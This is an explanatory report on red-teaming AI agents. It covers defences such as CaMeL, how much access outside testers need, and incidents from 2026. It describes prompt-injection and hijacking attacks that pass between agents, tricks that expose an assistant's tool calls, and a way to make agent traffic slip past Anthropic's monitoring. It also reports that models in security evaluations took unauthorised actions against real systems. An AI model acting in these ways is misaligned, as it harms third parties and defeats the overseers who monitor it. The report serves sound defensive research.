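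### Separating untrusted data from control

An approved list protects only one action. CaMeL, an agent design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to protect every action by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. One model sees the employee's request and writes a short program, for example to find a hotel page, extract the price and send a booking request. A second model reads the page and extracts the price, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program. A hostile instruction on the page can affect the price the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

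As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, this separation isn't enough, because an attacker can still change the data used in a legitimate step. If the program says to pay the deposit to the account given on the page, a false account number will redirect the payment without adding a step to the program. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against the company's rules before each tool call. One rule might forbid payments to any account number that came from a web page.

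According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while the agent's task performance remained comparable. But several agents that each use CaMeL can still fail together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three such agents, based on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent was asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

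The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted data, and their programs stayed the same. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated everything in the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Something similar happens to the travel assistant's false account number when the assistant saves it without its source, and again when the booking agent repeats it.

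Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent figure probably understates the danger from an attacker who knows about the weakness and targets it, as the researchers did in their example. They ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so these figures reflect only the protection of the agents' programs.

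The separation makes agents less useful, although Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models became more capable. Some tasks fit the design badly. If an employee asks the travel assistant to do whatever a client's email requests, the planning model can't write the program without knowing what the email says. The company also has to write and update the rules about data.

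### Testing the limits

The eight conditions provide a simple test of the approved list. With the list in force, no payments should go to unlisted accounts in any of the eight, however badly the model behaves. A single such payment means that the list can be bypassed, and the trace should help the tester find out how. She should also call the payment service directly with the assistant's credentials. If the service accepts an unlisted account, the list exists only in the harness or the prompt, and anything else that obtains those credentials can pay unlisted accounts.

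The limit may also be in the wrong place. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence against combined attacks, calls the harness the natural point of enforcement, because every action the model requests passes through it. But it notes that other programs and remote services can have effects that the harness doesn't detect. If the booking agent has the travel company's card details on file, it could pay the deposit itself, without the payment being checked against the list of approved payees. To test for this, the tester can switch off the payment tool, ask for a booking and then look at the card statement.

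The approved list is a store that somebody can write to, so it belongs on the graph. Suppose the assistant can propose new payees and an employee approves them. The hostile hotel page gets the assistant to save a note in memory. Because of that note, the assistant later proposes new account details, saying the hotel has changed banks, and the employee approves what looks like routine maintenance. *Agents of Chaos* warns that agents can undermine approval by giving misleading reasons or by spreading a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps. The tester should try to get an account onto the list by this route. She should also check that the assistant can still pay a genuine new hotel within a reasonable time, because employees who can't get their rooms booked are likely to look for a way around the list.

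## What access a red team needs, and whether more access finds more

The tests described so far require the travel company to provide different things, such as a view of the assistant's memory or a stand-in for the booking agent. Going through a list of these items with the red team will therefore be more useful than offering "full" or "limited" access.

Permissions to read, change and run part of a system are separate. For example, a company can let testers read its system prompt without letting them edit it, and a tester with only the chat window can run the whole assistant but can't read any of its parts.

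### What to ask for

| Access | Question it helps to answer | What testers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Which rules exist only as instructions to the model? | Read them, then remove a rule and see what changes |
| Tool definitions and code | What can each tool do, and does its description match? | Read both, alter a definition, call the tool directly |
| Permissions | What could an attacker reach through the assistant? | Read them, then try calls that should fail |
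| Memory contents and settings | What does the assistant save, and when does it retrieve it? | Read the store before and after a session, add false entries |
| Message formats and logs | Which agent supplied a false detail, and who received it? | Read the logs, alter one message |
| Full traces | At which step did an attack succeed or fail? | Read them |
| A resettable copy with test doubles | Does an attack work again from the same starting point? | Run it repeatedly, replacing one component at a time |
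| Safeguard settings | Which filter or limit stopped an attack? | Read them, then switch off one safeguard at a time |
| Contact with staff | Did the developers intend this behaviour? | Ask, and report urgent problems |
| Time | Can the team develop new attacks and repeat them? | Plan for several rounds |

Several of these items are worth little alone. For example, a tester can't safely switch off a payment limit without a test copy.

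In a 2025 penetration test, reading the code and running the system both helped the testers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a proprietary assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers, from IBM Research, had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy to attack. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. Once a command matched that list, the software skipped its check for forbidden commands, and two of the approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs.

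A careful reader of the code could have noticed both faults. By carrying out the attack, the testers also learned how much damage they could do. They gained control of the container (a walled-off software environment) where the assistant worked, and found that the container could reach stored copies of other repositories registered with the assistant.

Eykholt and colleagues say that having the code sped up their work but wasn't necessary. They think a determined attacker could have inferred much the same from the assistant's behaviour. Anyone able to post a bug report could attempt the attack, and formatting tricks could hide the malicious instructions from the person reviewing the report. The assistant also gave detailed feedback after failed attempts, so attackers could practise on their own repository. The claim that the code wasn't necessary is the testers' own judgement, and they don't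 say how much time it saved them.

### Three proposed levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale of access for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The scale combines access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about deployment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
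| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including written reasoning and versions without safety training | System prompt and affordances (permissions, tools and scaffolds) | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible next words | Also MCP configurations and inference settings, such as how the model samples its words | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations and other internal values | Also the scaffold's architecture, including how it builds prompts and manages the loop | More than 20 business days |

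The levels are meant to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They suit a test of a model's capabilities better than a test of the travel assistant. The scale doesn't specify access to an agent's stored memories, its rules for saving and retrieving them, or its messages with other agents. The closest item, at AL3, is information about how the scaffold filters outside sources of knowledge. The deployment column lists only what a company would disclose, so it doesn't specify whether testers may alter a tool definition or replace a booking agent.

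The scale puts both the scaffold's architecture and the model's activations at AL3. A travel company that rents its model could show testers every line of its scaffold and still not offer AL3, because it has no access to the activations. But Charnock and colleagues say that companies needn't provide the same level in every column. A red team for the travel assistant could reasonably ask for AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about deployment, plus access to the assistant's memory, the messages between agents and a resettable copy of the system.

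A red team also needs enough time to use the access it gets. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with short deadlines may be unable to use extra information, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. A team that gets the travel assistant's logs two days before its report is due will probably not find the false account number in them.

### What government testers received

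OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two collaborations, one of them on the security of an agent. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and act on a user's behalf. CAISI received early access, which OpenAI says helped it form an early understanding of the system's architecture, and later attacked the released product. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI saw source code, system prompts or tool definitions.

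CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in the released product. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The vulnerabilities were ordinary software flaws, and the product's other protections seemed to make them useless. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

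Accounts differ on who thought the flaws were harmless. OpenAI writes that CAISI thought so at first, while CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the belief to OpenAI's engineers. Either way, people with some knowledge of the design misjudged what an attacker could do.

In the other collaboration, which began in May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get past ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. It received far more access than OpenAI reports giving CAISI: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model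 security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of safeguards.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI says the access made the work more efficient and exposed failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also concluded from its work with the two institutes that deeper access can help testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

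These are informed opinions from companies that saw the work, but neither collaboration compared levels of access. The two institutes also had different aims, skills and amounts of time. No second team without early access attacked ChatGPT Agent, so we don't know whether such a team would have found CAISI's two flaws. An outsider could evidently have exploited them, since they were in the public product.

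### How far outsiders get

ZwillGen, a law firm that also tests AI systems, makes the most dramatic claim for chat access. Its Mondaq article, *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us*, describes a test of a consumer assistant that could run code and use online services. The testers say they used only the built-in chat to get the agent to give them lasting control of its backend with the highest privileges. They also removed its prompt-based guardrails and turned it into a tool for attacking other users of the platform. They say the agent carried out most of the attack itself because its developers had configured it to be autonomous and resourceful.

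If the account is accurate, a tester with only a chat window can sometimes find the worst kind of flaw. But the article names no product and gives no trace or success rate. The version on the firm's own site, ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), has omitted the episode since an update on 28 August, without explaining why. It instead describes general patterns from several assessments, and says that testers begin by mapping an agent's tools, permissions, state and connections to other services, which often reveals more capabilities than the product team intended. ZwillGen therefore doesn't treat chat alone as sufficient.

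Outsiders can also attack the software around the model. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that a security firm's automated attacker got into the consultancy's database without credentials or inside knowledge. It used SQL injection and learned about the database from error messages over 15 attempts. The platform's system prompts were in the same database, so an intruder could have rewritten them. An independent analyst cautioned that the firm, which sells such testing, had overstated what it demonstrated. SRLabs, another security company, reports that its testers could change the configuration of an enterprise assistant's agents and read every conversation on the platform.

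The attacks on the two business platforms exploited ordinary flaws in the applications, so these cases aren't evidence for chat testing. But they show that outside access includes more than the chat window, and that a skilled outsider may gain the access a company had declined to give.

A less intrusive method is to ask the agent what it can do. According to SC Media (2026), NVIDIA researchers presented an open-source scanner called AgentBreaker at the Black Hat security conference. It first asks an agent about its purpose, its tools and the scope of each tool. It asks in several separate conversations because one answer may be incomplete, and a model may withhold information if it detects a possible attack. The scanner then looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and adapts after each failure.

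An assistant can reveal some of the information in its trace through chat, even if it refuses direct questions about itself. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a customer's support assistant that refused every such question. When the tester asked for output in a data format instead of prose, the assistant revealed its tool calls with their arguments, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its safety classifier.

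*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates red teaming from outside, using only a basic description of the agent. The system writes 120 attack scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk, holds conversations of three to five turns with the agent, and has a model score the results against a checklist. The researchers tested it on two agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, each with four models. The highest average score was 65 out of 100, for privacy risks in the stock adviser.

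The score reflects the share of checklist items that the agent violated, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that 65 per cent of attacks succeeded. The researchers replaced scenarios that drew no worrying response from a well-protected agent, which probably raised the scores. Both agents had their two lowest averages in tool misuse and access control, where an outside tester has the most trouble seeing what happened. One low score was certainly misleading, because a model that crashed during the access-control tests received a zero, as if it had resisted every attack.

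Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its model. Their two agents had different jobs, tools and frameworks, so the experiment can't show which aspect of the architecture made the difference. They acknowledge that their method can't assess flaws that require analyzing the code.

### What an attacker gains from seeing the agent's actions

Methods for testing agents that are described as "black-box" often use more access than an outsider has. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a method in which the attacking model receives the agent's list of tools and, after each attempt, a record of the agent's actions. A tester who could only type into the travel assistant's chat window would have neither.

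Their experiments nevertheless come close to measuring how much one item in the inventory helps the attacker. In one condition, the attacking model saw its own earlier attempts and knew they had failed. In another, it also saw the agent's replies and actions. The table gives the share of initially refused test cases in which the attacker succeeded within three attempts.

| Target model | Attacker saw only its earlier attempts | Attacker also saw the agent's replies and actions |
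|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 52.2% |
| o4-mini | 49.6% | 55.8% |

The extra information helped by five to eight percentage points. The reported rates imply that each model initially refused only about 130 to 190 of the 384 test cases, so chance could explain the difference for any one model. But all three differences are in the same direction. The experiment probably overstates how much traces add to chat, because the attacker in the first condition didn't see the agent's replies. A chat tester who reads "I can't send passwords by email" already has some of the information in the trace. But these agents had simulated tools and little data, and a trace may help more with a complicated system.

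*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) automated the testing of two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with three models. The attacking system could see the public tool interface, any exposed files and the traces of its earlier attacks, but not the agents' private instructions or safety logic. Before each attack, it had to state why it expected the attack to work and what evidence would refute that explanation. It kept an explanation only after several tests had supported it.

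The researchers then allowed only one attack on each new case. Attacks based on the tested explanations succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best of five rival automated methods. However, the rivals had developed their attacks with a different model, which may account for some of the gap. The published attacks that came with the benchmarks would be a tougher comparison, since averaging their reported results in the same way gives a success rate of about 37 per cent.

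Mao and colleagues' method worked without private instructions, so the level of access doesn't explain its gain. Testing explanations seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed the component that audited explanations, success during the search hardly changed (74.0 against 72.5 per cent), but success on new cases fell by 17.8 percentage points. A red team that counts only successful attacks could miss this difference.

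### Adaptation or access?

The largest reported increase in attack success comes from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent based on an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model, using a random sample of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had set aside from the same environment.

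Access can't explain the jump from 11 to 81 per cent, because the testers had the same access for both attacks. AgentDojo's code is public, so they could read every tool definition before and after they wrote the new attacks. The new attacks were based on a study of this model's weaknesses. A company that shows a red team its architecture but asks it to run a standard set of old attacks could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

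Attackers still need some feedback to adapt. Testers running a public benchmark can repeat an attack as often as they like and check whether the email went out or the file disappeared. An outsider attacking the travel assistant through a hotel page might wait days to learn that the attack had failed, and still not know why. CAISI didn't test whether red teamers who saw only the agent's replies would also have reached 81 per cent.

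The new attacks also worked well in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, which they were not designed for. CAISI infers that real attackers might succeed without detailed information about the environment. That weakens the case for secrecy as a defence, and suggests that outside testers could use attacks developed elsewhere. But the four environments share one harness, and the agent used the same model in all of them. The result is weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against an unfamiliar harness with its own memory rules or approval steps.

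Repetition may also explain what looks like a benefit of access. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, as in Gray Swan's competition on indirect injection, so repetition helped less than it would have with independent attempts. A team with a copy of the agent that it can reset can make 25 attempts in an afternoon, while a team planting web pages may manage one, so the first team could find more simply because its tests run faster.

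The skill of the attacker also matters. SC Media reports that in NVIDIA's work on AgentBreaker, further training raised a small open model's "exploit success rate" from 52.4 to 66.1 per cent with no change in the information available to it. (SC Media gives a separate "attack success rate" of 14 per cent for the trained model and doesn't define either term.) An experiment that gave the more skilled team more access would overstate the effect of access.

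### Finding a flaw, explaining it and judging how likely it is

Suppose a tester reads the code of the travel assistant's payment tool and, within ten minutes, finds an undocumented setting that skips approval. She can point to the line that causes the flaw. An outsider might have needed weeks to find the same setting, or might never have found it. Open architecture helps testers find and explain flaws like this, but how quickly she found it is a poor guide to how likely an attacker is to use it.

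The explanation of why an attack worked determines what the company repairs. Because they had the code, Eykholt and colleagues could tell the GitHub assistant's developers why their list of approved commands failed. Someone who knew only that one attack had worked might have told them to block that command. Testers with traces can sometimes get a useful explanation without the code. For instance, Mao and colleagues found that a coding agent would make six routine edits that together removed a security check. They wrote repairs for the conditions their explanations identified, and attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points.

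Testers with open architecture tend to bypass obstacles that affect how likely a flaw is to cause harm. An attacker has to discover the flaw, get malicious content to the right place and avoid detection long enough for the attack to work. OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts while AISI worked, which made it easier for AISI to keep trying. Towards the end of the collaboration, AISI developed an attack that defeated all of the biological safeguards, but set off a large number of moderation flags in the process. OpenAI expects that such flags would eventually have got a real attacker banned.

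A test that doesn't close flagged accounts can report a much higher success rate than some attackers would achieve. As a rough example, suppose an attack takes 200 attempts to develop, each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of raising a flag, and the third flag closes the account. An attacker would have about a 24 per cent chance of completing the 200 attempts with fewer than three flags. If the finished attack then works half the time, the test would report 50 per cent, but an attacker starting from nothing with one account would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. An attacker who can easily open new accounts would do much better, and the 50 per cent figure is still right for one who buys a finished attack.

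Knowledge of the architecture can also make testers underestimate a flaw. The two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent looked useless because of protections elsewhere in the design, until CAISI found a way around those protections. Similarly, a tester who reads that the travel company's payment service accepts only approved payees might dismiss a flaw in the assistant's memory, even though an attacker could use it to get an account added to the approved list.

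The most sensible procedure is for the red team to find and explain flaws with as much access as the company can provide, then try to exploit each one again from an attacker's starting point with all safeguards on. If the second attempt fails, the company still has to decide whether to repair the flaw, because an employee or a tool supplier starts with different access than a stranger does, and the safeguard that stopped the attack may change.

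### A trial that would settle more

Casper and colleagues argue from what each kind of access can reveal in principle, as do Cen and Alur. The studies above add examples, but none compared what similar red teams found when given different access to the same complete agent. A trial could do this by giving each team a copy of the travel assistant.

The organisers would recruit teams of equal size, matched for experience, and assign them at random to four conditions. Some teams would get only the chat window. Others could also plant emails and web pages. A third group would also get documents, such as prompts, tool definitions and permission lists, but could change nothing. The remaining teams would have full architectural access, including traces, memory, test doubles and a resettable copy. Comparing the last two conditions would separate the value of reading about the system from the value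 of changing and running it. All teams would have the same number of days and the same software for generating attacks, and none could talk to the others.

The trial should also include outside teams with extra time, because companies might prefer to spend money on more outside testing rather than on opening their architecture. If three weeks of outside testing found as much as one week with open architecture, companies could choose between them based on cost and confidentiality. Every team should record how many attempts it made, so that analysts can tell whether the open teams found more because they understood the system or because they could run more tests.

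Judges who don't know which team made a report would then merge duplicates, reject false alarms and rate the severity of each flaw. A separate group of checkers would then get a description of each flaw and try to exploit it with only an outsider's access. The checkers would need a fixed and fairly generous amount of time because, in CAISI's experience, a flaw can look unexploitable at first.

Suppose the teams with open architecture report eleven real flaws on average and the teams with product access report six. If checkers can exploit all six of the product-access teams' flaws but only seven of the eleven, the teams with open architecture have found almost twice as many flaws but only one more that an outsider could exploit. The other four could still matter if a supplier turned dishonest. The checkers' results would show whether an outsider could exploit a flaw after being told about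 it. How often the product-access teams found the same flaw unaided would better indicate whether a real attacker would discover it.

If the number of flaws found varies between teams with a standard deviation of three, the trial would need about 16 teams in each condition to detect an average difference of three flaws with 80 per cent power (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 3²). Four conditions would need 64 teams, not counting the teams given extra time. A first trial might compare only product access with full architectural access, using 32 teams. The organisers could also plant flaws in the assistant, such as a tool that accepts any payee and a memory that never expires, to see which of them the teams miss, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

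Starting with automated attackers would be cheaper. Researchers could run the same attacking model hundreds of times, giving it only the agent's replies in some runs and adding tool definitions, memory contents or traces in others. Zhou and colleagues have already done this for a single step, by withholding or supplying the record of what the agent did. The results would apply directly only to automated attackers, because a person reading a payment tool's code may notice something that no model was looking for, or miss a flaw that a model would find by trying every parameter.

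## The costs, dangers and terms of giving testers access

A developer may refuse to open its architecture to testers even if it accepts that they would find more that way. The travel company would have to let strangers read its payment code, take engineers off other work to explain it, and perhaps delay a release until the red team finishes. Tests with working tools can also harm people who have no connection to the company, as happened several times in 2026.

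### Leaks, staff time and delays

A leak could let a competitor copy the assistant's design or let a thief use the description of an attack. The red team's computers may be the easiest place to steal either from. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential that lets software use a model, and had later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

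If testers work on site, the material need not leave the building. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes precedents from other industries. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they inspect, with read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, experts read the opposing side's source code on that side's secured computers and may not take copies away. But testers on site also overhear conversations and learn how the engineers approach problems, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. A contract can stop them from joining a competitor for a time, though this makes good testers harder to recruit.

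Temporary accounts limit the damage if somebody steals a tester's password, which could otherwise stay valid for months. A dishonest tester can still copy files while her account works. Logs show which files she opened, but the company may not read them until after she has copied the files. If developers control the testers' notes and records, outsiders have less reason to believe the findings.

The two sides can agree in advance who will read the report, how long the company has to make repairs and what a public version will leave out. But a court can override a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Secrecy can also harm others. If the red team finds a flaw in the currency converter, the supplier's other customers remain exposed until somebody tells them.

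Staff have to vet the testers, set up their computers and answer their questions. The engineers who can best explain the assistant's memory are probably also building its next version, so answering questions takes time from that work. Much of the staff's work resembles taking on a new employee, and a standard contract and a single contact person can reduce the rest. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the costs substantially, but they don't measure either.

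If the company updates the assistant every two weeks, a test of 20 business days, or four weeks, will produce a report on a version that is two updates old. If the red team tests a copy while development continues, a release doesn't have to wait for the report. But a serious finding may arrive just before the launch, and the company then has to choose between delaying it and releasing the assistant with a known flaw.

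The company can save the red team's attacks and run them automatically on each new version. This catches old flaws that return, but old attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is, as CAISI's work with AgentDojo showed. The company and the testers should therefore agree on which changes require new attacks, such as a different model, a new tool that can spend money or a new rule for saving memories.

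### When the test itself does harm

A successful attack on an assistant with working tools moves money or sends data, rather than just producing text as it would in a chat test. If a red team ran 500 attacks and one in ten diverted a deposit of 200 euros, the company would lose 10,000 euros. It might recover the money, but it could not undo the leak if an attack sent an employee's passport details to a stranger. Testers also switch off safeguards to find out what each one does, which removes protection against accidents.

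The accidents of 2026 happened in a different kind of test, in which the agent plays the attacker and has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. As with the travel assistant, the danger is that an agent with real tools may act on systems that aren't part of the test.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing firm that supplied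 it.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In another, the model's actions affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model hadn't known existed. The earliest run was in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case a few days later. One of its models had reached a real website from an Irregular environment, again because the environment was unintentionally connected to the internet and the fictional target shared its name with a real one.

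Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which models misbehave when they get online, because Anthropic had selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and in many of them it may never have done so. The count also left out a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the AI agents used for the search had missed the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

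Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later partly withdrew this description because the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

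One model did stop its attack after identifying the target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from various points in the same transcript. A test environment therefore has to be safe even if the model makes poor decisions.

AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

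AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to OpenAI, the task prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits.

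The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the test, so it learned of them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the test prevented it.

### What a safe test needs

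Testers need to check isolation before a test starts. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was online. A tester can set up a harmless server outside the environment and try to reach it from every place where the assistant or one of its tools runs code, including the MCP servers. If any attempt gets through, the test shouldn't begin. She should repeat the check whenever the set-up changes. Fictional hotels and companies also need names that no real business uses. Internet standards reserve domain names ending in ".test" for testing.

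If a test needs material from outside, testers can set the network to allow connections only to a short list of sources. AISI is adding such controls. Isolation makes a test less realistic, because a stand-in for the payment service won't have the real service's flaws. To make it more realistic, testers can copy real web pages into the environment, then make a few closely supervised calls to the real payment service using the company's own accounts.

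All the credentials in the environment should belong to test accounts, such as a mailbox of invented emails and a payment account that can't send real money. Testers should cancel the credentials after each run. This can't undo what an agent has already done with them, but it makes any that leak much less useful. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public view.

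The written scope should specify which systems and accounts the testers may attack, which people they may contact and how any attacking agent may use the internet. If the test includes the real booking agent, the firm that runs it has to agree. An attacking agent's prompt should include these limits, but the network also has to enforce them because the agent may ignore or misread them. Testers shouldn't tell the assistant under attack about the test, since this could change its behaviour.

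Stop conditions are events that end a run at once, such as a connection to an unlisted address, the use of a real credential or a message to a real person. Software should check for them during the run, and a named member of staff should have the authority to shut everything down. The conditions should depend on what the agent does, not on how it explains its actions. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

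Finally, the testers should record the exact configuration: the model version, prompts, tool definitions, permissions, starting memory, network rules and which safeguards were on. They can then repeat an attack after a repair, and readers can tell which version of the assistant the results describe. The record can also expose mistakes before the test begins. For example, comparing Anthropic's prompt with the actual network settings would have shown that they did not match on internet access.

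### What the rules require

A red team that wants to inspect the travel assistant has no general right of access. The rules that come closest to granting one apply to companies that develop AI models.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary for these companies. Those that sign must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The code's benchmark for adequate testing time is 20 business days, the same as the minimum in the access levels described in the previous section. An evaluator may need to know about a model's system prompt and tools to test it properly, but the code is about access to the model. It doesn't require a travel company that rents the model to give anyone access to its payment tool or its assistant's memory.

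According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, draft rules from the spring of 2026 would give the European Commission access to a provider's model weights, its hosting infrastructure and whatever its own employees can access. The Commission could also inspect the state of a running system, which could include the harness and logs of an agent that the model's provider runs itself. But these powers would be for a regulator investigating providers of general-purpose models, and a private red team couldn't use them.

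AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. Its first version dates from December 2025, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that the Forum designed it for outside evaluations of developers' systems, so it could apply to an agent. But it covers the conditions under which evaluators work and does not list an agent's parts, so testers who need the travel assistant's retrieval logs should ask for them by name in their contract. Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether an evaluation met such a standard, because the parties often keep their contracts private.

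Illinois's SB 315 is mainly about how developers manage risk. Under the provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite, large frontier developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they are complying with the law. Neither provision mentions an agent's tools, memory or messages. An auditor might examine these to check a particular claim, but could also confirm compliance without testing an agent.

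Access to an agent's architecture depends mostly on what a company agrees to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, proposes shared terms and levels for secure access in a report that Google supported. Shared terms would make contracts easier to write and compare but wouldn't oblige a company to sign one.

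### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer's offices with roughly the same access as the employees who assess the same risks. They can use internal systems, read documents and question staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on the agents that AI developers use for their own work, but many of their arguments also apply to agents that companies offer to customers.

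Most outside evaluators have so far tested models by sending prompts and receiving outputs through an API. Charnock and colleagues consider this insufficient because an agent's risks also depend on its permissions, how the developer monitors it and what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify its accuracy, and it would quickly go out of date.

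A pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 supports this argument. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to misidentify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day.

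Both flaws were in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone could not have revealed them. The pilot doesn't show how much access METR needed to find them, because no second team tried with less.

Access can also be much narrower than an employee's. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating an incident at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

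It is unclear who should pay for such work. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. It can afford this because of its donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Smaller organisations may not attract as much support. An article in Tech Policy Press calls donations unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend less on any single developer but still on the industry, and whoever ran the fund could favour undemanding evaluators.

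A travel company would probably pay its red team directly. A fixed fee agreed before the test would keep the payment from depending on the results, but the testers might still soften their report in the hope of being hired again.

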